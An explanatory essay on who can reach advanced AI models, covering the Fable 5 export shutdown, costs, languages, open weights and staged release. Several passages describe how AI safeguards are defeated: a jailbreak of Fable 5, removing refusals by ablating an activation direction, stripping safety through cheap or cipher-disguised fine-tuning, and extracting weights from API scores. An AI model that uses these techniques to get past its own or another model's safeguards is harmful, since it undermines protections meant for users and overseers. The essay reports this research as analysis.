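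The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. If that's right, the bypass added practically no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government had still not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, when The Next Web published *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

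To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's specific concern about foreign nationals.

### Was using Fable 5 an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

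The letter cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, about military-intelligence uses by users from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country, except for lawful US residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither text settles whether someone who uses a hosted model has received an export.

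Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States may count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department has written that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

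The department could reply that users can distil the model, collecting enough of its answers to copy some of its abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. The comparison is a good argument against the department's reading of the rules, but it does less to answer the security worry, because developers distil models all the time.

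The case that raised the question most directly ended without a court ruling. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, had lost access to the model their work depended on. The company called the harm "existential". It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

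The order was meant to improve security, but it interrupted an ally's safety test when the UK AI Security Institute lost access to the two models it was evaluating. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. The model was three days old, so it's unlikely that any hospital relied on it yet. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would have done much more damage.

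The government has kept open the option of restricting access to models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no review by other departments. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the new voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. All of them were in the United States, according to *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026).

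### Price, language and data rules

Price is a more ordinary barrier. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. A basic subscription to a leading chatbot costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year. In countries the World Bank classes as low-income, the average income is roughly $1,100 a year or less, so a subscription would take more than a fifth of it. Free versions exist, but they usually have tighter limits or weaker models.

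Language can raise the price further. Hosts charge API customers by the token, and in 2023 researchers at Oxford found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. Developers have since narrowed the gap. With GPT-4o, for instance, OpenAI cut a sample Gujarati sentence from 145 tokens to 33.

The quality of answers also varies by language. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on prompts that were about 96 per cent English, and found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Newer models handle far more languages, but speakers of a small language still depend on the host to decide that their language is worth the effort, because they can't add their own texts to the training data.

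Monitoring for misuse can also exclude institutions that could pay and have staff who speak English, but aren't allowed to hand over their data. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks. A hospital or law firm that forbids its suppliers to store confidential records can't accept this, and Anthropic admits that the policy has hurt it with customers.

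Other organisations want their data on machines that no foreign company controls. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands have removed Microsoft from public-sector systems. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four companies are American, so a European agency with such a policy would struggle to use the model.

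### Forbidden uses and hidden weights

A company that hosts a closed model can accept a customer and still refuse some of their requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many security requests that are probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, and passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The maintainer of a small open-source program who wants to search it for flaws therefore gets less help than a vetted partner with access to Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted these false alarms to offer the model's other abilities widely, which is a fair trade for most customers but a poor one for this maintainer.

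The best-known customer to be refused is the Pentagon. It wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company rather than address a real security concern. The two sides were still in court in Washington and California in late June 2026, The Next Web reports. People who dislike both uses may be glad that a company could refuse them, while others will object that its managers overruled an elected government on a matter of defence.

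Researchers have to measure and alter a model's weights, not just read its answers, to find out which internal activations make it refuse or how quickly further training removes the refusals. Outsiders have done this many times with open-weight models but can't do it independently with Claude. Developers can make exceptions for researchers they choose, but they can easily withdraw them, and in June even the UK AI Security Institute lost ordinary access.

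### Whose preferences does the model follow?

Users of a closed model also have little influence over how it behaves. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that training fitted the model to "a specific group of people", mostly these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

The group did not even agree among themselves. Two contractors comparing the same answers picked the same one about 73 per cent of the time. If every comparison had divided them in the same proportion, it would have been about 84 to 16, because

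0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

The reward model would then score the majority's answer higher by log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. Suppose that the model was equally likely to give either answer before reinforcement learning, and that β, the strength of the penalty for drifting, is 0.2. If training maximises the RLHF formula exactly, the odds in favour of the majority's answer become

e^(1.66/0.2) ≈ 4,000 to 1

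So about a sixth of the contractors would see the answer they prefer once in 4,000 attempts. Real training is less exact, and some of the disagreement came from carelessness or from answers that were about equally good. Still, a single score for everyone lets a majority crowd out a minority almost entirely. That matters a good deal if they disagree about religion, though hardly at all if they disagree about the length of a summary.

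There is some evidence that the 40 contractors' preferences weren't unusual. OpenAI also asked contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the 40 did. But the second group came from the same staffing companies, and both groups were comparing InstructGPT with a model that often failed to answer the question.

Later projects asked a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers. People from different backgrounds raised different subjects, and the models' ranking depended partly on who rated them. Developers that hire raters in different countries can therefore end up with different models.

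In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles with broad support. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Public input evidently doesn't have to make a model less capable. But all the participants came from one country, and the researchers still had to decide how to turn the votes into training.

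Users of a closed model can partly change how it responds. Anyone can ask for blunter answers or for a Catholic view of a question, and a business can give the model standing instructions. If the host offers fine-tuning, customers can also train the model on their own examples. These changes must stay within the host's limits and last only as long as the host allows. Customers can't replace the reward model with one trained on their own community's ratings, or read everything the original raters were told to prefer.

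The host also decides whether to replace the model that a customer's instructions run on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a personality they liked. In response, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying users.

### The power to cut people off

A few companies make most of these decisions, and the US government can overrule them. Some Europeans had long warned of an American "kill switch", and Nolan describes the June order as the first time Washington effectively used one. She reports that the EU depends on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing. She also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

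Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said after the order that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has expressed a broader worry that two dominant powers could each control part of the world through their technology.

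The ability to switch off a closed model gives less power over customers who have alternatives. In June customers could use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model instead, and most of them probably lost little more than time. An order covering every leading American model would have been far more serious, particularly for countries with no comparable developer. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, still doubts that Europe should race to build its own equivalent. She argues that if the best American models are only a few percentage points better, closing the gap may not be worth the cost, and Europe could build smaller models and form alliances with like-minded countries.

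The power to cut people off also makes closed models easier to control. A government that found a truly dangerous flaw would want to be able to stop the model within hours, as happened with Fable 5. In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that the letter arrived without warning and gave no details. Better procedure would protect American companies from arbitrary orders, but it would do less for a French or Indian customer, who has no vote on the law.

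Defenders of closed models can argue that hosting has included far more people than it has shut out. More than a billion people now use AI, many through free apps on an ordinary phone. Most of them could never run a leading model themselves. GLM-5.2, for example, needs eight data-centre chips. A free app is much more useful than model weights to someone in Lagos or Dhaka who wants help with a job application.

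That's a strong answer to the criticism that closed models are only for the rich. But it doesn't help the Venezuelan, the hospital or the researcher, and a cut-off or an unannounced change in behaviour matters more when a billion people use the model. A company can also offer a free app without keeping its weights secret, as DeepSeek does with models that anyone can download. It's harder to say who would pay for the most expensive models if any rival could host them for less.

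## Do open weights reach the people whom closed access leaves out?

A student in Havana and a hospital in Lyon can both download an open-weight model but may be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility, which people often treat as the same thing. A model is available if its developer has released it, and accessible to someone if they have what they need to use it.

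Solaiman and colleagues sort the requirements for using a model into three groups. Resourcing covers hardware, electricity and money. Technical usability covers skill and software, such as a chat window. Utility covers what the model can do for the person, including whether it works in their language. By this standard, a closed model can be more accessible than an open one, since people need only a phone and an internet connection to use a free app.

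### How much hardware does a model need?

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it, and it's easy to work out how much they take up:

memory in GB = weights in billions × bytes per weight

Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion weights and offers a version that stores most of them in one byte each, about 744 GB in total. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory, so this version needs at least ten of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists that model at 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 GB and need at least eighteen H100s.

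| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 data-centre processors with 80 GB each |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1 | 744 GB | 10 of the same processors |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 0.5 | 59 GB | One of the same processors |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 1 | 27 GB | A powerful workstation |
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 0.5 | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
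| A very small model | 1.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.75 GB | A phone |

These figures are minimums, because developers usually store some of the weights more precisely than the rest, which makes the files larger than the formula gives. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the one-byte version of Qwen3.8-27B at about 31 GB. Kimi K3's files come to 1,560 GB and would fill twenty processors instead of eighteen. Downloading Kimi K3 at 10 megabits per second would take two weeks.

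The processors also need memory for the text the model is working on. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20 per cent extra, though a very long conversation can take more than that. With that allowance, GLM-5.2 needs twelve H100s, or seven of the newer H200s, which have 141 GB each and usually come in servers of eight. At the early-2025 price of roughly $32,000 each, eight H200s cost about $256,000, excluding the rest of the server.

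### Why a large model is expensive to run alone

A hospital that could afford the hardware for Kimi K3 would still need an engineer who could get the model running. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user describes running it on sixteen H200 GPUs across two servers. The first software the user tried loaded too much onto each GPU, and its replacement needed two fixes before it worked across both servers.

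The model then produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request, or 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. These speeds allow a rough estimate of the cost of a million tokens, assuming the processors cost $512,000 and run constantly for four years at their full 700 watts each, with electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

| | One request at a time | 54 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a million tokens | 16.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
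| Electricity | $28 | $3 |
| Share of the processors' price | $240 | $28 |

Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. A lone user with free machines would still pay nearly twice that for electricity. The user's setup was not fully tuned, and its total speed was still rising at 54 requests, so a skilled operator could do better. But large models become affordable only when many people share the hardware. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more processors, which suits a cloud company or a government better than a clinic.

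### What a smaller model can't do

A laptop can run a small model without an internet connection, and free software such as Ollama makes it fairly easy to install. Small models are less capable than larger ones, however. DeepSeek measured the difference in January 2025, when it published R1 together with smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Its tests included graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, on which random guessing scores 25 per cent.

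| Model | Weights | Science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Smaller versions | 32 billion | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| | 8 billion | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| | 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The version of R1 with 32 billion weights keeps most of the full model's score at a twentieth of the size. The version small enough for a phone does little better than guessing on the science questions. Small models have improved since then, but so have large ones, and Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 93.5 per cent on the same science test.

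Many jobs don't need a highly capable model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that people use models with a few hundred million weights for search, tagging and document processing, and models with a few billion for programming and reasoning. A clinic could sort its letters with a small model on one ordinary computer, and the letters would never leave the building. Relying on the same model for a difficult diagnosis would be unwise.

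### Who is using open models?

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times as many as a year earlier. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1.15 billion of these downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen. American models accounted for 723 million and European models for 163 million.

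These figures show where the models came from, not where the users live, and they count file requests rather than people. A company whose automated test downloads a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a hospital that downloads one copy for 5,000 staff adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were for models with fewer than ten billion weights. Across all the open models on its site, Hugging Face puts the median download at 406 million weights, far smaller than a typical chat assistant. The large totals are therefore weak evidence of how many people gained an assistant they previously lacked.

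Estimates of use by country are more helpful. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports about 25 per cent for Iran and 23 per cent for Syria. OpenAI serves none of these six countries. DeepSeek's share is 11 to 14 per cent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to Republic World (2026).

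DeepSeek evidently reaches people whom American companies exclude, but it's less clear that its open weights are the reason. Microsoft also credits DeepSeek's free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and promotion by partners such as Huawei. ClickOrlando notes that DeepSeek tended to be common where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. A company could do all of this without releasing its weights. Open weights let a phone maker or a local firm run the model on its own servers, so they may account for some of this reach, but Microsoft doesn't separate their effect from that of the free chatbot and the promotion.

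A high market share can also mean a large part of a small market, and Belarus and Cuba both had low AI use overall. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries. It also sells access to OpenAI's models, so it is not a neutral observer of DeepSeek.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries has kept growing. In the first half of 2025, 22.9 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 13.1 per cent in the Global South. By early 2026 the figures were 27.5 and 15.4 per cent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, although the ratio barely changed. Open weights haven't closed the gap, but nobody knows how wide it would be without them.

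### What researchers choose

There is better evidence about scientists, because they name the models they use in their papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Dunivin then looked at papers that relied on a single family of models, because a paper that compares many models is weaker evidence of what its authors prefer. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026. The share using open-weight families rose to 44.0 per cent, and Qwen accounted for half of that.

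China is a useful test case because OpenAI doesn't serve it. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates the following choices for 2026:

| | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers in China use open weights much more than researchers elsewhere, as one would expect if closed access excluded them. But nearly half of their papers used a closed model, so the exclusion was far from complete. The true share of open models is probably higher, because Dunivin couldn't find the authors' countries for most of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

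Dunivin points out that researchers in China were no keener than others on open models from elsewhere, and concludes that a general commitment to openness can't explain the pattern. Price, performance in Chinese and support from local institutions could all contribute, and the data can't separate their effects from the effect of exclusion. The motive matters for predicting whether scientists will keep using Qwen, though it may not matter much to a researcher who was shut out. Those who chose Qwen for its price or quality could leave if Alibaba stopped publishing good models.

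### Does publishing the weights make a model cheap?

When anyone can host a model, customers can switch to a cheaper host without changing models. This competition should push the price towards the cost of running the model. That cost depends heavily on how many weights the model uses for each token, and many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time.

In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 cost $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Llama 3.1 405B, also open-weight, cost $16 from outside hosts. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, so competition could not have made Llama as cheap.

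The same difference shows up in 2026. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion weights per token and costs $4.40 per million tokens of output, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, and Moonshot charges $15 for the same amount of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says that, unlike R1, Kimi K3 "was not priced as a discount substitute". Rivals may undercut Moonshot now that they have the weights, but they would need a great deal of hardware.

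Someone who writes a few letters a week could use a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 for small change, while a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month. They would still need a card that the host accepts and a way to send requests to the model.

### Adapting a model to a neglected language

Published weights don't guarantee good language coverage. Solaiman and colleagues compared the languages that developers listed for four leading models. The two open-weight models had the longest and shortest lists, with about 70 languages for DeepSeek V3 and eight for Llama 3.1. The closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 27 and 13. These lists don't show how well a model handles each language.

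What open weights add is the chance to improve a language without waiting for the developer. The usual method is to continue the original training on text in that language, then train the model to follow instructions in it. Updating all the weights takes a lot of memory, about 3,250 GB for Llama 3.1 405B, or 41 H100s. An adapter is much cheaper. It leaves the original weights W alone and trains two thin tables of numbers, A and B, whose product is added to them:

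new weights = W + B × A

If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of two matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, holds 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. A university can train an adapter for a mid-sized model on one good processor, although a small adapter may not be enough to teach the model a language that hardly appears in its training data.

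Open weights let AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, adapt existing models to Southeast Asian languages. It built the first versions of its SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, then switched to improving open-weight models from companies such as Google and Meta. For one version, it trained Google's Gemma 2, which has nine billion weights, on about 200 billion more tokens, a fortieth of the eight trillion Google had used to train the original. The added text covered eleven languages used in the region, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. In AI Singapore's own tests, the new model did better on the region's languages than others of similar size. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat then used SEA-LION as the basis for Sahabat-AI, which also handles Javanese and Sundanese. Because the weights were open, neither project depended on Google to approve it or to support Javanese itself.

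Switzerland took the more expensive route of training a model from scratch. In September 2025, two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The text covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. The developers report that the larger version, with 70 billion weights, translated between German and Romansh better than Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, so a company seems unlikely to make it a priority. The data and code are also public, so Swiss institutions can check what went into the model.

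The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, developed under a South Korean government programme to build national AI models that can compete with the largest. Its makers planned the main training around 512 Nvidia B200 processors running for roughly 70 days, or about 860,000 processor-hours, which few countries with neglected languages could afford.

Closed developers also improve their models' performance in a language when its market is attractive. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft gives this improvement as one reason that AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9 to 30.7 per cent during 2025. Hardly anyone there used DeepSeek. But Korean has many speakers, and they are fairly rich. Open weights matter more for languages such as Lao and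 Romansh, whose speakers would bring a company much less revenue.

### Research that needs the weights

In 2024 a group led by Andy Arditi used the weights of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion, to examine how they refuse harmful requests. As a model reads a request, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged them over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and took the difference:

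r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers then removed from each list of activations x whatever part pointed along r:

new x = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and x · r̂ measures how far x points in that direction. After this change, the models mostly stopped refusing. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused even harmless requests. The experiment explains why refusal training is fragile much more precisely than chatting with a model could. It also gave attackers a way to disable refusals with little computation and no further training, so access to the weights helped both researchers and attackers.

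Public weights also make it easier to repeat old experiments, but Dunivin warns against overstating this benefit, because most open-weight developers keep their training data private and being able to repeat a study doesn't give researchers a reason to do it. Hardware also limits research. A university with one H100 can study a model with eight billion weights in detail, but it can't load Kimi K3, and its findings from the small model may not hold for the large one.

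### Inherited censorship

People who adopt a model also adopt its developer's decisions about what it should say. DeepSeek R1, for example, often refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or gives the Chinese government's position. Users of DeepSeek's own app can do little about this, but someone with the weights can train the model further to try to change its answers.

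In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, an open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 such topics and collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages for the training. Researchers at Northeastern University later tested a smaller version and found that it largely resisted censorship. But when they stored its weights in fewer bytes to save memory, some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back. People with modest hardware routinely shrink models this way, so they may get back some of the censorship that Perplexity removed.

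A model that consistently favours one side of a dispute is harder to correct than one that refuses to answer, because refusals are easy to notice, while whoever trains the adapter has to know what to look for to find a bias. This applies to American models as well, and further training by a company such as Perplexity adds that company's own views.

### Who gains most?

Organisations with their own computers and engineers can get nearly everything that open weights offer. They can keep confidential data in-house, adapt the model, and continue using it if a foreign government orders its developer to cut them off. They also have enough users to keep expensive processors busy. Hugging Face reports that over 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its site, though an account doesn't show how much a company uses open models.

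Most of these companies could have bought a closed model, so open weights mainly save them money or give them more control. Someone in Cuba may go from having no good assistant to having one, a bigger change for that person even though it hardly affects sales or download figures. On this view, people who had no alternative each gain the most, provided that somebody else runs the model for them.

Whoever adapts or hosts an open model for others might be a company, a university or a volunteer. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Many of these developers shrink large models, adapt them and pass them on, so they help decide what a person with an ordinary computer can run. People who rely on a host are still subject to someone else's prices, rules and monitoring. Dunivin says that scientists' dependence "is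 being distributed rather than dissolved". A student in Havana who uses DeepSeek's app depends on a company in Hangzhou instead of one in San Francisco. Because the weights are public, another host could take over if DeepSeek shut her out, but she would have to find one that serves Cuba at a price she can pay.

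## What release options lie between open and closed?

A developer can give outsiders some of the benefits of open weights without publishing its best model. It can run the model for them, let chosen people study or download it, or publish one version at a time. These options differ in what users receive, what the developer can see, whether the developer can withdraw access, and who still gets no access.

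### Structured access through an API

AI researchers usually upload a model with the paper that describes it so that others can check the results. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane points out that the uploaded model is also a working machine. Such models have a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people first treat them as scientific knowledge and only later as a possible hazard.

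Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and gives outsiders only its outputs. Shevlane analyses this as a change in the rules about who may have, use, alter and pass on a piece of knowledge. Researchers who publish a model under the usual academic rules can demand a citation but have no right to stop anyone from using it, while a developer that offers access through an API keeps that right.

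Shevlane credits the API with two strengths. "Risk disaggregation" means the developer can allow one use and block another, whereas publishing the weights allows every use at once. "Iteration" means the developer can change the rules as it learns. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for well over a year and dropped it in November 2021, when it thought its safeguards were good enough. If removing the list had gone badly, OpenAI could have brought it back.

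An API still leaves out people in countries the host doesn't serve, people who can't pay, and institutions that can't share their data. It also gives customers little control over how the model works, though hosted fine-tuning can give them some.

### Hosted fine-tuning

With hosted fine-tuning, customers upload examples, the host trains a private version of the model on them, and customers use that version through the API. A law firm can teach the model its house style without holding the weights. The host sees both the examples and the later requests.

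Inspecting customers' fine-tuning examples isn't always enough for a host to prevent misuse. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A filter could catch openly harmful examples, so in 2024 a group led by Danny Halawi hid theirs. They taught GPT-4 a cipher, then trained it on harmful exchanges written in that cipher. Each example looked innocuous, but the resulting model followed enciphered harmful requests 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary customers have little reason to write in cipher, though, so a host that monitors how the model is used after training may still notice something odd.

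Customers who pay to fine-tune a model through an API don't own the result. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, the versions that customers had fine-tuned stopped working too.

### Access for researchers

Some research needs more than answers. A host could show chosen researchers the model's internal activations, or let them send in experiments for its own staff to run. But detailed outputs can give away part of the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token it might produce next:

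scores = W × h

The table W stays the same for every prompt, so someone who collects the scores from enough prompts can work out the length of the list h and then reconstruct W, apart from the choice of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20, using features of the public API that OpenAI then restricted. W is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it, but the attack explains why hosts are wary of offering every researcher the raw scores.

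A host can avoid this by having researchers work on its premises or under contract. The host then learns what they are studying and can choose researchers it expects to be friendly. The UK AI Security Institute has tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, but few academics have the institute's bargaining power.

Researchers who test a model without special permission risk being banned or sued. Terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and someone who tries 500 jailbreaks to measure how often they work looks just like an attacker. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from bans, for example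 by letting a university or another independent body approve researchers in advance. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

Protecting researchers' accounts from bans probably matters more from day to day than protecting researchers from lawsuits, because a developer can ban an account in seconds, while a lawsuit takes years. The developer's promise can't bind the police or a third party whose data appear in an answer. Attackers could also use a safe harbour with no checks as cover, so somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. An independent body would decide this more fairly than the developer, which may not welcome the researchers' findings.

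### Gated downloads and licences

Meta's gate around its first LLaMA model failed within about a week, when someone posted the weights publicly. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the weights on, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak is then

50 recipients: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

1,000 recipients: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

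A single leak is enough to defeat gated release, since the developer can't get the leaked copies back. Gated release may therefore work for a handful of auditors, but it probably won't for a whole research community.

A licence can forbid certain uses of a model, although it doesn't prevent copying. The licence of BLOOM, an open-weight model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbade using it to give medical advice. Such a term would restrain honest clinics but not quacks. Meta's terms for Llama ruled out military use, yet in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could do little else.

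Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 but restricts their use by some large companies. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the licence as almost identical to the permissive MIT licence, with one added condition. A company that sells others access to the model, and whose group had revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that everyone else may run the model, fine-tune it and sell services based on it without a review.

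The condition is an odd way to prevent misuse, because it applies to the giant cloud companies, which already have staff and software for catching abusive customers, but exempts a criminal gang that runs the model on its own server. It makes more sense if Z.ai worries about how a huge host would protect millions of users, or wants some control over its largest potential competitors. The condition is at least enforceable, because a company with $10 billion in revenue has a lot to lose by ignoring it.

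### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text predictor whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It planned to publish larger versions as it learned more.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What else happened |
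|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | OpenAI warned of misuse and withheld its training code |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI began sharing larger versions with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released the full model |

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners' research was less reassuring. Cornell researchers found that readers gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the May version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but thought this too unreliable to use alone.

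The fears about GPT-2 were reasonable but early. The model tended to drift off topic after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist could get better articles from a cheap human writer. A few years later, covert propaganda did become common with language models that could follow instructions. OpenAI could read public posts and talk to partners, but it had no logs of what people did with their downloaded copies of GPT-2, so its monitoring would have missed a discreet fraudster.

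Staging has a statistical weakness as well. Suppose a developer gives a model to 300 early users and none of them misuses it. The highest rate of misuse, p, that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1 per cent

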